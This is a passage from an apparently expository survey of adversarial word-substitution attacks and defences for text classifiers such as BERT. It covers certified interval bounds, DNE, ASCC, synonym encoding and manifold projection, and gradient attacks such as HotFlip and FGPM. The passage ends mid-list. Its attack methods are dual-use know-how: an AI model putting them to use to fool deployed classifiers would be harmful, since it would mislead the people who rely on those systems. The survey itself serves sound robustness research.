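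The same bounds can guide training. Jia and colleagues minimised

(1 − κ) L + κ U,

where L is the ordinary loss, U is the upper bound on the loss over all allowed swaps, and κ sets the balance. They started with a tiny box around each word and expanded it to full size during training.

The table shows their results on 1,000 IMDB reviews for a convolutional network, which processes short runs of neighbouring words. The network's true accuracy against the worst allowed swaps lies between the two columns. The attack gives an upper limit because it can miss harmful swaps, and the certificates give a lower limit.

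| Training | Certified | Under genetic attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1% | 7.9% |
| With random synonym swaps added | 0.3% | 35.2% |
| On interval bounds | 74.2% | 75.0% |

The uncertainty in the last row is less than one point, which no attack alone could achieve. Computing the certificates for the 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while the genetic attack took over three hours.

However, clean accuracy fell from 89% to 81%. The network reached only 86% on the training reviews, and making it deeper or wider did not help. One would expect this if defending the whole box is too hard, though Jia and colleagues also mention poor optimisation as a possible cause. They had already reduced the spare volume in the box by adding a layer that learns to rearrange the word vectors so that a box fits them better. Without this layer, no convolutional network they trained exceeded 52.2% certified accuracy.

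*Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) tested the effect of region size more directly by replacing GloVe vectors with counter-fitted ones, which place synonyms closer together. This raised the share of verifiable examples by up to 33.2%. That gain was for a network with ordinary training, so it came from tighter bounds rather than a change in the training objective.

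They also used the hull for the first layer. A linear layer reaches its extremes at the corners of a hull, so it is enough to pass each single-swap version of the sentence through the layer and record the smallest and largest outputs. In the example above, this would give exactly 0.7. To allow up to three swaps, they moved each corner three times as far from the original sentence. From the second layer on, they had to use boxes again.

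Network depth is the main obstacle to using interval bounds. Huang and colleagues studied shallow networks and expected the bounds to loosen in deeper ones. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports no usable result for interval bounds on BERT, because the intervals grow exponentially with depth. The paper's own method certified 76.45% of IMDB reviews.

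### Sampling from the hull

Training on the hull itself means giving up these interval certificates. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2020) accepted this loss in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* to get a method that works with any network, including BERT. Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble (DNE) replaces every word vector in a training text with a random mixture of the vectors for the word and its synonyms.

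The mixing weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates lists of non-negative numbers that add up to one. Its parameter α controls how even the weights are. With three words, a small α tends to give weights such as (0.97, 0.02, 0.01), which put the mixed point close to a real word, while a large α gives weights such as (0.35, 0.33, 0.32), which put it near the middle of the hull.

A gradient search then makes the mixture more harmful. Changing the weights directly could make them negative, so DNE writes them as

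β_j = exp(η_j) / Σ_k exp(η_k)

and moves the unrestricted numbers η in the direction that lowers the probability of the correct label. Whatever values η takes, the result stays in the hull, so the search never needs a projection. DNE trains on every point along the path. Because each point is a mixture, the weight update also moves the vectors of all the synonyms together.

At test time, DNE samples 16 mixtures of the incoming text and averages the predictions, giving more weight to confident ones. If an attacker has changed "clever" to "crafty", DNE mixes "crafty" with its own synonyms, perhaps including "sly", which may not be on the synonym list for "clever". So during training, DNE expands the hull to include two-hop neighbours, the synonyms of a word's synonyms, at no more than half the expected weight of the direct ones.

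On IMDB, Zhou and colleagues tested an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word. Under the genetic attack without its language-model filter, accuracy was 77.2% with DNE, 64.3% with interval bounds and 32.0% with training on adversarial texts. DNE's accuracy on unaltered texts was 88.2%, 1.6 points below the undefended network. Its advantage over training on adversarial texts did not extend to a simpler network that averages the word vectors, where training on adversarial texts also reached 77.2%.

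Removing one component at a time gave the following results on IMDB.

| Version of DNE | Clean accuracy | Under genetic attack |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 86.2% | 75.4% |
| Without two-hop neighbours | 86.1% | 30.4% |
| Without the gradient search | 87.8% | 40.8% |
| Updating only the original word's vector | 86.2% | 62.6% |
| One sample at test time | 85.8% | 66.0% |

The second row is evidence against the idea that the smallest hull is best, since enlarging it added 45 points. This is probably because DNE samples at test time. It has to handle mixtures around whatever word the attacker chose, so the region it needs to defend is larger than the hull of the original word. But the extra space can lower clean accuracy. In one setting, raising the weight of two-hop neighbours from 0.02 to 0.5 times that of direct synonyms improved accuracy under attack from 75.6% to 78.2% but reduced clean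 accuracy from 85.6% to 81.6%.

### Keeping the search near real words

Even within the convex hull of a word's synonyms, most points do not correspond to any word. An equal mixture of eight synonyms, for example, is not a word, so an attacker cannot type it. Dong and colleagues addressed this with Adversarial Sparse Convex Combination (ASCC), which searches the hull but favours points near its corners, where the actual synonyms lie.

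ASCC represents the i-th word of a text by the mixture

v̂_i = Σ_j w_ij v_ij, with w_ij = exp(ŵ_ij) / Σ_k exp(ŵ_ik),

where v_ij is the vector of the j-th allowed substitute, the word itself included. As in DNE, the search adjusts the unrestricted numbers ŵ. To favour real words, it penalises the entropy of the weights,

H(w_i) = −Σ_j w_ij log w_ij.

The entropy is zero when one word has all the weight and highest when all words have equal weight. For three words, it is 1.10 when the weights are equal and 0.39 when they are 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05.

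The full training objective is

min_{θ,φ} E [ max_ŵ ( −log p(y | v) − (α/L) Σ_i H(w_i) + β KL( p(· | v) ‖ p(· | v̂) ) ) ].

- θ stands for the classifier's weights and φ for the word vectors, so training adjusts both.
- v is the original text's vectors, v̂ is the mixtures, y is the correct label and L is the number of words.
- The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered text. The search cannot affect it.
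- The second term is the entropy penalty, averaged over the words. It steers the search and has no direct effect on the classifier's weights.
- KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the predicted probabilities move when mixtures replace the original vectors. The search increases it and training reduces it.

The weights α and β are fixed at 10 and 4, and the search takes ten steps per batch. The table shows the results for an LSTM on IMDB. PWWS is a greedy attack that orders its word swaps by each word's importance and how much its best replacement hurts the model's prediction.

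| Region used in training | Clean accuracy | Genetic attack | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.5% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Ball | 84.6% | 20.1% | 11.7% |
| Box, with interval bounds | 76.8% | 64.7% | 59.6% |
| Hull (ASCC) | 82.5% | 79.0% | 77.1% |

On the LSTM, the hull beats the box by 14.3 points under the genetic attack and is also more accurate on unaltered text. But the methods differ in more than shape. The box method trains on a guaranteed upper bound, while ASCC trains on the worst point a gradient search finds. Interval bounds also do worst on the LSTM, because they get looser with every word. The hull's advantage was smaller on the convolutional network, where it scored 78.2% and the box scored 75.0%.

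The entropy penalty gives cleaner evidence, since only its weight changes. Without it, the convolutional network's accuracy was 75.1% under the genetic attack and 61.6% under PWWS. With the weight α set to 10, accuracy rose to 78.2% and 75.7%. Training near real words therefore helps even within the hull. Raising α to 15 lowered accuracy under the genetic attack to 76.1%, perhaps because the search was too constrained to find harmful mixtures.

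On BERT, ASCC raised accuracy under the genetic attack from 16.4% to 70.2% but lowered clean accuracy from 92.2% to 77.5%. A developer whose system is rarely attacked would be very unlikely to accept this trade-off.

### When the attacker uses another list

All these results assume that the attacker takes substitutes from the same list that the defender trained on, which favours the defender. Li and colleagues argue that this is unrealistic, because a defender cannot control which synonyms an attacker uses. They trained BERT on AGNEWS with and without access to the attacker's list, then attacked it with TextFooler. The table includes SAFER, a defence that averages predictions over random synonym swaps.

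| Defence | Same list | Different list |
|---|---|---|
| DNE | 44.9% | 28.7% |
| ASCC | 39.0% | 28.2% |
| SAFER | 46.6% | 31.8% |

Undefended BERT scored 19.1%, so DNE's improvement over it shrank from 25.8 points to 9.6, and ASCC's from 19.9 to 9.1. More than half of each method's improvement depended on having the list. FreeLB++, which needs no list, reached 51.5%.

This is the most serious objection to synonym regions, but the experiment probably makes them look somewhat worse than they are. The attacker's list came from counter-fitted vectors and the defender's from plain GloVe vectors, which mix antonyms in with synonyms, so the defender's list was worse as well as different. A hull that contains both "expensive" and "inexpensive" has the same fault as the ball it replaces. A fairer test would give the defender another good list, such as one from a dictionary.

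Li and colleagues report that about 70% of the words in the defender's list also appeared in the attacker's, and that for those words the attacker's list contained 73% of the defender's synonyms. The share of the attacker's synonyms that the defender had covered would be more useful, because each uncovered synonym could allow an attack.

Even with the attacker's exact list, DNE and ASCC scored below FreeLB++, so a better list may not be enough to close the gap. The ball did far worse in Dong and colleagues' comparison, but that comparison used an LSTM and balls with a radius of at most 1, so it does not show that a ball must do worse on BERT.

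### Why a guarantee needs a list

Defenders of certified training can reply that a guarantee requires a stated set of texts, because a certificate proves that no text in that set changes the prediction. On this view, the list specifies the set, and others can inspect and improve it.

The value of such a proof depends on how much ordinary attacks miss. Huang and colleagues measured this on short film reviews by checking every permitted combination of up to three changes and comparing the result with HotFlip, an attack that uses gradients to choose replacements. HotFlip missed most of the failures of a network with adversarial training, whose accuracy against typing errors was 74.9% under HotFlip but only 25.8% under the exhaustive check. Training on interval bounds gave 73.1% on both tests.

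For synonyms, the difference was much smaller. The adversarially trained network scored 76.8% under HotFlip and 74.6% under the exhaustive check. The network trained on interval bounds scored 76.5% under the exhaustive check, 1.9 points higher, but clean accuracy fell from 85.0% to 81.7%. The synonym lists were short, producing at most 5,136 altered versions of any sentence, against 1.4 million for typing errors. Longer texts and lists produce more versions that an attack could miss, so the proof should be more useful there.

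The reply is sound for certificates but not for DNE or ASCC, which depend on the list without offering a proof. Their reported results are accuracies under particular attacks. A certified method also can't simply adopt a very large list, because each added word can only enlarge the box, which loosens the bounds and can reduce clean accuracy. Jia and colleagues allowed up to eight neighbours per word, while TextFooler considers up to 50.

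### Bounding the slopes instead

A more recent method trains without a synonym region. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, limit how strongly a network's outputs can respond to its inputs. Their growth bound matrix M has a row for each output and a column for each input coordinate. The entry M_ij is at least as large as the steepest slope of output i with respect to coordinate j, anywhere in the input space. If a swap changes the input by δ, then

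|F_i(x + δ) − F_i(x)| ≤ Σ_j M_ij |δ_j|.

For example, if a row of M is (0.5, 2) and a swap moves the vector by (0.2, 0.1), the corresponding output can change by at most 0.5 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.3. Training adds the sum of all the entries of M to the loss as a penalty. The synonym list is needed only after training, if someone wants to calculate δ for particular swaps and prove that they don't change the label.

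Bouri and Saoud derived the matrix for LSTMs, convolutional networks and S4, a state space model that processes a sequence by updating a running summary of it. On IMDB, a bidirectional LSTM trained with the penalty reached 77.8% accuracy under the genetic attack, compared with 76.8% for ASCC and 67.8% for interval bounds. Its clean accuracy was 89.6%, compared with 89.1% for ordinary training and 84.3% for ASCC. An epoch took 25 seconds, compared with almost five minutes for interval bounds. S4 remained weaker, with accuracies between 42.6% and 52.6% under three attacks.

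The gain in robustness over ASCC is small here, so the main improvement is that clean accuracy did not fall. The paper also reports a certified accuracy of 84.3% on IMDB, but the same number appears in its results as accuracy under the particle swarm attack. Surviving that attack does not prove that no other substitution would change the prediction. The LSTM and S4 formulas give bounds for a single step, in which the network reads one word. Certifying a whole review would require propagating the bound through all the later steps, and interval bounds get looser as they are propagated.

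BERT scores highest, with 90.6% accuracy under TextFooler on 500 IMDB reviews and no loss of clean accuracy. But Bouri and Saoud give no matrix for BERT's attention layers, and they describe using BERT to supply the vectors for a smaller network on top. A bound on that smaller network does not limit how far a swapped word can move BERT's own output. The comparison with other defences is also uneven. The scores for FreeLB++, DNE and ASCC match those in Li and colleagues' benchmark, where TextFooler could change at most 10% of the words in a review, whereas Bouri and Saoud ran TextFooler with its default settings.

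## Can the embedding space itself be made more robust?

Synonym swaps work because synonyms have different vectors. Some defences therefore move the word vectors, while others leave them in place and correct the vector the model computes for the whole text.

### One code for each group of synonyms

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding*, put a lookup table in front of the classifier. It replaces each word with a code word that stands for a group of synonyms, and the classifier trains and predicts only on the encoded text. They built the table from counter-fitted vectors as follows:

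1. Go through the dictionary from the most frequent word to the least, skipping words that already have a code.
2. Find the word's ten nearest neighbours within a distance of 0.5.
3. If any neighbour has a code, give the word the code of the nearest such neighbour. Otherwise, the word becomes its own code.
4. Give the same code to every neighbour that has none.

An invented dictionary contains, in order of frequency, "big", "strong", "large", "solid" and "substantial". "Big" becomes the code for itself and its neighbour "large", and "strong" becomes the code for itself and its neighbour "solid". "Substantial" is a neighbour of both "large" and "solid", but "large" is nearer, so it gets the code "big". An attacker who replaces "large" with "substantial" leaves the code unchanged, but replacing "solid" with "substantial" changes it from "strong" to "big".

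This gap also keeps the method usable. "Substantial" joins one group instead of merging the two, so the table avoids most of the accuracy loss caused by giving all linked synonyms one vector. An LSTM with synonym encoding scored 86.8% on unaltered IMDB reviews, compared with 87.3% for ordinary training and the 71.3% that Dong and colleagues got from full merging.

BERT's accuracy on IMDB under the genetic attack rose from 40.7% to 89.3%, almost equal to its clean accuracy of 89.5%. Wang and colleagues attacked only 200 texts per model, but the gain is far too large to be sampling error. With the words in a random order, the method was much less robust, though still better than adding adversarial texts to the training set.

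Encoding removes the differences between words in a group. To test whether this matters, Wang and colleagues replaced 10% of the words in news stories with arbitrary words, and an ordinary convolutional network lost only 2.4% in accuracy. This is weak evidence that the loss is harmless, because a news story usually contains several words that indicate its topic. Clean accuracy after encoding is a better measure, and BERT's fell by 0.5 points on news stories and 2.8 points on IMDB.

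### Pulling synonyms together and pushing other words away

Yang, Wang and He (2022), in *Robust Textual Embedding against Word-level Adversarial Attacks*, let training decide how close synonyms should be. Their method, Fast Triplet Metric Learning, adds a penalty for each word w in the training text:

L_tr(w) = mean of d(w, s) over S − mean of min(d(w, u), α) over N + α

- S is the set of up to eight synonyms of w, and s is one of them.
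- N is a set of eight words drawn at random from the dictionary, and u is one of them.
- d is the straight-line distance between two word vectors.
- α is a margin, set at 0.7 times the average distance between words before training.

The first term pulls a word's synonyms closer, and the second pushes other words away. Once a random word is further away than α, it stops affecting the loss. Without this cap, the model could lower the loss indefinitely by pushing words further apart.

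Suppose α is 6 and "clever" has two synonyms, at distances 3 and 5, and two random words, at distances 4 and 9. The synonyms average 4. The random word at 9 counts as 6, so the random words average 5, and the penalty is 4 − 5 + 6 = 5. If training moves the synonyms to 0.5 and 0.7 and the nearer random word to 5.8, the penalty falls to 0.6 − 5.9 + 6 = 0.7. The penalty reaches zero only when the synonyms have the same vector as "clever" and every random word is at least 6 away.

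The full loss is the usual classification loss plus the average penalty over the words of the text. Training needs no search for adversarial examples, because if every word is close to its synonyms, replacing words with synonyms keeps the text close to the original.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on IMDB, on Yelp reviews rated one to five stars, and on Yahoo! Answers, which has 1.4 million training questions in ten topics. They attacked 1,000 texts from each dataset. The table gives their results for BERT on IMDB.

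| Defence | Clean | PWWS | Genetic | Particle swarm | Minutes per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.4% | 16.6% | 8.1% | 1.9% | 11 |
| Synonym encoding | 89.9% | 72.3% | 70.5% | 69.2% | 11 |
| ASCC | 81.3% | 65.1% | 65.4% | 63.1% | 100 |
| Triplet method | 91.3% | 81.2% | 81.5% | 80.0% | 12 |

On the other two datasets, BERT's accuracy under the particle swarm attack rose from 0.7% to 55.0% for Yelp and from 7.3% to 70.0% for Yahoo! Answers. Clean accuracy fell two to three points on each.

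Synonym encoding does much worse here than in its original tests. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the attacker using eight neighbours per word instead of four. A longer list allows more swaps between words with different codes.

They also looked at where "substantial" ended up, since it belongs to two groups of synonyms. Its average distance was 0.0004 to one group, 3.85 to the other and 6.69 to an unrelated group. The triplet method practically merged the word with one group, as synonym encoding does, but kept it nearer to its other synonyms than to the unrelated group. Replacing it with a synonym from the more distant group still moves the vector a long way, so it could change the label.

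Pushing unrelated words away is necessary. Clean accuracy was lowest when α was set to zero, which left only the pull. Yang and colleagues suggest that without the push, words with several meanings draw all their groups together until the model can no longer distinguish them.

BERT needed an extra change because it splits rarer words into pieces, and a split word has no single vector to move. Yang and colleagues added whole words to the vocabulary until it covered the 50,000 most frequent words in the dataset, which nearly doubled the vocabulary to 59,734 entries. Accuracy under PWWS was 81.2% with this vocabulary, but 64.7% when they covered only 30,000 words.

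### Robust vectors in an ordinary network

If the protection lies in the word vectors, moving them to another network should protect that network too. Dong and colleagues tested this with vectors from ASCC, a method that trains on harmful mixtures of a word's synonyms.

Like DNE, ASCC changes the vectors of all the synonyms at once. If the mixture is v̂ = Σ w_j v_j and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to v̂, the j-th synonym's vector receives the gradient w_j g. The search tends to give more weight to more harmful synonyms, so their vectors should change most. FGM instead perturbs the original word's vector v to v + δ and treats δ as a constant during training, so v receives the whole gradient and the synonyms' vectors receive none from that example.

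Dong and colleagues froze the finished vectors in a new LSTM and trained the rest of the network normally. Yang and colleagues ran the same kind of test with triplet vectors they had trained in a convolutional network. Both tests used IMDB, and each pair of rows comes from one set of experiments.

| Frozen vectors in an LSTM | Clean accuracy | Under genetic attack |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe (Dong and colleagues) | 88.5% | 7.9% |
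| ASCC | 84.1% | 73.4% |
| GloVe (Yang and colleagues) | 89.4% | 4.0% |
| Triplet method | 87.9% | 80.8% |

An LSTM with full ASCC training reached 79.0%, so the vectors alone gave most of the protection. A developer can therefore run robust training once and reuse the vectors, but the new network must accept vectors of the same length, and these experiments reused them only on the dataset they were trained on.

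### Does the protection survive a new list of synonyms?

Synonym encoding and the triplet method, like DNE and ASCC, depend on a synonym list, and the attackers in these tests drew from the same kind of list as the defender. Formento and colleagues reduced this dependence by working on the vector for the whole text. They noticed that in BERT's later layers, the vectors of adversarial texts form clusters apart from those of the originals, even though the meanings should match. Their defence, SemRoDe, attacks 10% of the training texts once. It then adds to the classification loss a penalty on the distance between the two sets of vectors, so that training draws the clusters together. The distance measure, maximum mean discrepancy, compares the averages of the two sets after a nonlinear transformation.

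On short film reviews, BERT's accuracy under TextFooler rose from 13.8% to 39.0% when SemRoDe trained on TextFooler's own examples, and to 38.2% when it trained on examples from PWWS, which takes synonyms from the WordNet dictionary. Changing the synonym list lowered accuracy by less than one point, whereas it had removed more than half of DNE's and ASCC's gains on news stories. FreeLB++ reached 16.4% in the same comparison. Clean accuracy fell only from 86.0% to 85.8%, but TextFooler still fooled the defended model on more than half of the reviews that the model had classified correctly.

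### Projecting a text back onto the normal surface

Nguyen and Luu (2022), in *Textual Manifold-based Defense Against Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, propose a defence that relies on a conjecture from image research rather than a synonym list. The conjecture is that natural inputs lie on or near a manifold, a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it, and that adversarial examples lie off it. If so, moving an input back to the nearest point on the surface should remove much of the attack.

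The method works on the single vector the fine-tuned model computes for a whole text. In BERT, this is the last-layer vector of a marker at the start of the text.

1. Compute this vector for every training text.
2. Train a generator to turn random numbers z and a category c into vectors that a second network cannot tell from real ones. A third network learns to recover c from a vector.
3. For a new text with vector t, use the third network to choose the category, c_t.
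4. Draw several random z, generate a vector G(z, c_t) from each, and keep the one closest to t.
5. Classify that generated vector instead of t.

The generator uses categories because earlier studies had found that text vectors form separate clusters. The generator is continuous in z, and a continuous function maps a connected set to a connected set, so without categories it could only produce a single connected surface. With categories, it can produce a separate piece for each one. When the generator had no categories, BERT's accuracy under BERT-Attack on IMDB fell from 33.7% to 4.3%.

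The table shows the main IMDB results for BERT, on 1,000 reviews. The attacks could change at most 10% of the words.

| Defence | Clean | PWWS | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2% | 6.5% | 2.3% | 1.0% |
| ASCC | 88.5% | 15.1% | 12.4% | 11.2% |
| DNE | 90.0% | 25.7% | 23.0% | 20.6% |
| SAFER | 92.3% | 41.4% | 39.1% | 30.7% |
| Projection | 92.2% | 38.7% | 44.2% | 33.7% |

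ASCC's 12.4% accuracy under TextFooler is far below the 63% to 70% that Yang and colleagues measured with attacks that used words from the defender's list. The attacks and their limits also differ, so the list may not explain the whole drop.

Projection did better with RoBERTa, reaching 66.8% accuracy under TextFooler, and on news stories it raised BERT's accuracy under attack from 27.9% to 50.0%. But on Yelp reviews, DNE kept BERT at 43.8% under BERT-Attack, compared with 28.6% for projection. For the large version of BERT on news stories, projection raised accuracy under BERT-Attack only from 26.2% to 30.0% and lowered clean accuracy by 1.8 points.

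Training needs no adversarial examples, but classifying 1,000 reviews took 56 seconds instead of 27. Nguyen and Luu did not try an attack designed around the projection. The projection's random draws may also mislead a greedy attacker, who chooses each swap using small changes in the model's probabilities.

### Do adversarial texts leave the surface?

Nguyen and Luu measured the distance from each vector to its projection onto the learned surface. Vectors of adversarial texts were clearly further from the surface than those of ordinary test reviews. Vectors of texts with the same share of words randomly swapped for synonyms were about as close as those of the originals, so swapping words alone did not cause the shift.

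This fits the conjecture, but it also has a simpler explanation. Fine-tuning pulls the text vectors of each class into their own region, and an attack stops as soon as the label flips. The altered text's vector may therefore end up in the sparsely filled gap between classes, far from any normal text. This would also explain the poor result without categories, because a single connected surface has to cross that gap, and projection could leave a vector there. If so, the defence works by moving borderline texts back towards a class, and the surface may not need to be a true manifold.

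### What the tests on token embeddings show

*Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) tests the manifold assumption on the input embeddings of four generative models. Each model's input embeddings form a table with one vector per token. For each token, the paper counts the tokens within a radius r as r grows. On a smooth surface with d dimensions, the count grows roughly as r^d, so a log-log plot of the count against r is a straight line with slope d. The paper rejects the manifold hypothesis at a token if the slope changes significantly, at a threshold of p = 0.001.

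The last column below is the threshold multiplied by the vocabulary size, which is the number of rejections we would expect by chance if every neighbourhood were regular.

| Model | Tokens | Rejections | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 50 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 32 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 32 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 50 |

The counts alone are therefore weak evidence that irregular tokens are common, but the smallest p-values are much stronger evidence that some exist. They range from about 5 × 10⁻⁹ to 3 × 10⁻⁷, while the smallest of 50,000 chance results would typically be around 2 × 10⁻⁵. Even a true rejection could mean either that the surface is not smooth or that it is smooth but sharply curved.

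Robinson and colleagues' second argument uses all the tokens. A connected manifold has the same dimension everywhere, but their estimates vary widely. In Mistral, a quarter of the tokens had an estimated dimension of 9 or less at small radii, and another quarter had 220 or more. Dimension is hard to estimate when points are sparse, however. For Llemma, both quartiles and the median came out at 4,096, the full width of the space, which suggests the method had reached its upper limit.

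None of this refutes Textual Manifold-based Defense. Robinson and colleagues warn that embeddings of individual tokens differ from an embedding of a whole sequence. They tested the first layer of generative models, while the defence uses one vector from the last layer of a fine-tuned classifier. The defence also allows for a surface made of several pieces.

They do prove that irregularities can pass through a typical transformer to its output, but the proof requires a condition that the defence rarely meets. For a text of w tokens, it needs more than 2wd/ℓ output vectors, where d is the dimension of a manifold that contains the token embeddings and ℓ is the width of the embedding space. For Mistral, where ℓ = 4,096 and their median estimate of d is 48, a single output vector is enough only for texts of up to 42 tokens, while IMDB reviews average more than 200 words.

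*Exploiting the Layered Intrinsic Dimensionality of Deep Models for Practical Adversarial Training* (Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues, 2024) measured how far adversarial examples fell outside the normal region at each layer, approximating that region by the directions in which ordinary inputs vary most. In BERT and RoBERTa, the examples lay further outside in later layers, which supports projecting at the last one. In the generative models LLaMA-2, Vicuna and Mistral, they lay furthest outside at the first layer, so a projection at the last layer would probably have less to correct. The approximation is flat, so it cannot show whether the normal region is a curved manifold.

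## How can word vectors and gradients speed up the search for adversarial words?

TextFooler and similar attacks run the classifier once for every candidate word. A single gradient calculation can estimate the effect of all the candidates. The estimate is rough, and the methods below differ mainly in how much they rely on it.

### The first-order estimate

Suppose a word has vector v and a possible replacement has vector v′. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to v, the replacement changes the loss by approximately

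(v′ − v) · g.

FGM uses the same linear approximation, but it can move a word's vector in any direction, whereas this search must end at the vector of a real word. One forward and one backward pass give the gradient g for every position in the text. Scoring each candidate word then takes only a subtraction and a dot product.

In an invented example, "clever" has vector (1.0, 1.0) and gradient (2, 1). Its two synonyms are "smart" at (1.3, 1.1) and "crafty" at (1.1, 1.4). Moving from "clever" by (a, b) raises the true loss by 2a + b − ca², where c sets the curvature.

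| Replacement | Move | Estimated rise | True rise, c = 1 | True rise, c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| smart | (0.3, 0.1) | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| crafty | (0.1, 0.4) | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.57 |

With slight curvature, the estimate is a little too high but still ranks the words correctly. With c = 3, it ranks them wrongly, so the attacker can miss a word that would have worked. If the loss starts at 0.20, "crafty" raises it to 0.77, which lowers the probability of the correct label to 46% and flips the predicted label. "Smart" raises the loss only to 0.63, which leaves the probability at 53%.

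The size of the error depends on the second derivatives of the loss, which measure how fast the slope changes. If T_jk is at least as large as the second derivative for coordinates j and k everywhere along the move δ, the error is at most

½ Σ T_jk |δ_j| |δ_k|.

For "smart" with c = 3, this limit is ½ × 6 × 0.3² = 0.27, exactly the difference between 0.70 and 0.43. Doubling the length of a move doubles the estimate but quadruples the limit, so the estimate is most reliable for close synonyms.

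Curvature matters for defence too, because a network can have a gentle slope at the original text and a steep one nearby. *S-GBT* adds a penalty on the second derivatives to Bouri and Saoud's penalty on the slopes. For a bidirectional LSTM on IMDB, this raised accuracy under PWWS from 76.8% to 86.1% on reviews that the network classified correctly before the attack. Clean accuracy fell by 1.2 points on IMDB and 6.6 points on Yahoo! Answers.

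In *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024) measured how often the estimate is right for retrieval models, which find documents that match a query. Any token in the vocabulary could be a replacement. The estimate ranked the best token first 9% of the time and in the top ten 58% of the time. That is far better than chance with tens of thousands of tokens, but the top-ranked token is usually not the best, which suggests using the estimate to make a shortlist and then running the model on each word in it. The estimate probably ranks synonyms better, since they are fewer and lie closer to the original word, but the paper did not test this.

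### HotFlip

In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) used the estimate to attack a classifier that reads text one character at a time. They represent each character as a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 at that character's place in the alphabet. Changing character a to character b subtracts 1 at a's place and adds 1 at b's, so the estimated rise in the loss is the derivative for b minus the derivative for a. A character's embedding is its one-hot vector multiplied by the embedding table, so this difference equals (v′ − v) · g.

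After each flip, the attack recalculates the gradient. A beam search that keeps b versions of the text and makes r flips needs about br forward passes and as many backward passes. Computing the exact loss for every possible flip would take about br × L × V forward passes for a text of L characters and an alphabet of V characters. With ten versions, five flips, 200 characters and an alphabet of 70, using gradients reduces about 700,000 forward passes to about 50 forward and 50 backward passes.

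On news stories, the beam search fooled the classifier more than 90% of the time, even when success required 90% confidence in the wrong label. The changes hardly affected human readers, whose median accuracy fell from 87.5% to 85.7%.

The attack found far fewer examples when Ebrahimi and colleagues applied it to whole words. They required each replacement to have the same part of speech as the original word and a cosine similarity to it above 0.8, and they excluded words such as "the" and other forms of the original word. One or two swaps fooled a sentiment classifier on only 41 sentences, or 2% of those it had classified correctly. For example, a negative review called "Enigma" a good name for an obtuse film, and changing "good" to "terrific" flipped the predicted label. The low count probably reflects the strict rules more than the quality of the gradient estimate, since later attacks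 with longer synonym lists and more swaps succeeded much more often.

### The Fast Gradient Projection Method

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method against Synonym Substitution*, used the estimate to choose both the word to replace and its replacement:

1. For each word in the original text, list the words within a distance of 0.5 in a counter-fitted vector space.
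2. Run one forward and one backward pass to get the gradient at every position.
3. At each position, choose the synonym with the largest (v′ − v) · g.
4. Make only the swap with the largest value across all positions.
5. Stop if the label has flipped. Otherwise, return to step 2.

The name comes from the dot product, which equals the length of the gradient times the length of the move's projection onto the gradient's direction. A distant synonym gets a low score if the move to it is mostly perpendicular to the gradient. The lists from step 1 stay fixed, so repeated swaps at one position cannot drift away from the original meaning. The attack can change at most 25% of the words.

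The table shows the time each attack took on 200 news stories, and the accuracy it left, for an LSTM.

| Attack | Seconds | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90.5% |
| Gradient signs only | 1,676 | 61.5% |
| Greedy, testing every synonym | 643 | 35.0% |
| PWWS | 28,203 | 30.0% |
| Improved genetic attack | 47,142 | 26.5% |
| Fast Gradient Projection | 29 | 31.0% |

Across three datasets and three networks, the method was on average nearly 20 times as fast as the greedy search and 970 times as fast as the genetic attack. The comparison with the greedy search is the better guide to how much time the gradient saves. Switching from a convolutional network to an LSTM increased the greedy search's time from 276 to 643 seconds, but it increased PWWS's from 122 to 28,203 seconds and the genetic attack's from 965 to 47,142. Differences in the code therefore probably explain much of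 the 970-fold speedup.

Using the estimate usually weakened the attack only slightly, though it did worse on some combinations of model and dataset. For an LSTM on Yahoo! Answers, the attack using the estimate left accuracy at 17.0%, compared with 12.5% for PWWS and 5.5% for the genetic attack.

This speed let Wang and colleagues generate new adversarial texts against the current weights throughout training. If x′ is the altered version of a text x, L is the loss and s is the network's list of label scores, they minimised

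½ L(x) + ½ L(x′) + ½ ‖s(x) − s(x′)‖.

The last term, called logit pairing, penalises any difference between the scores for the two texts. On news stories, it raised a convolutional network's accuracy under the genetic attack from 75.0% to 88.0%, with 91.8% accuracy on clean text. Ordinary training gave 30.0% under attack and 92.3% on clean text. Logit pairing without the loss on the altered texts reached only 29.0% under attack. This is surprising because ASCC also trains on the original texts plus a penalty on changed predictions, and it works. The strength of the penalty may explain the difference.

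These tests used only 200 texts per dataset and did not include BERT. In a later comparison on IMDB, *S-GBT* reports weaker results for the method. With a convolutional network, its accuracy under PWWS was 63.6%, compared with 74.0% for ASCC and 75.9% for interval bounds. Its clean accuracy was 85.0%, 4.7 points below ordinary training. With a bidirectional LSTM, its accuracy under PWWS was 72.2%, close to ASCC's 74.2% and above the 67.5% for interval bounds.

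### Stepping towards the decision boundary

The gradient of the loss shows which way to move but not how far away the decision boundary is. Meng and Wattenhofer (2020), in *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, estimate the nearest point on the boundary and choose real words that move the text towards it. They split the classifier into an encoder, which turns a text into one vector, and the layers that assign a label to that vector. Each round has four steps:

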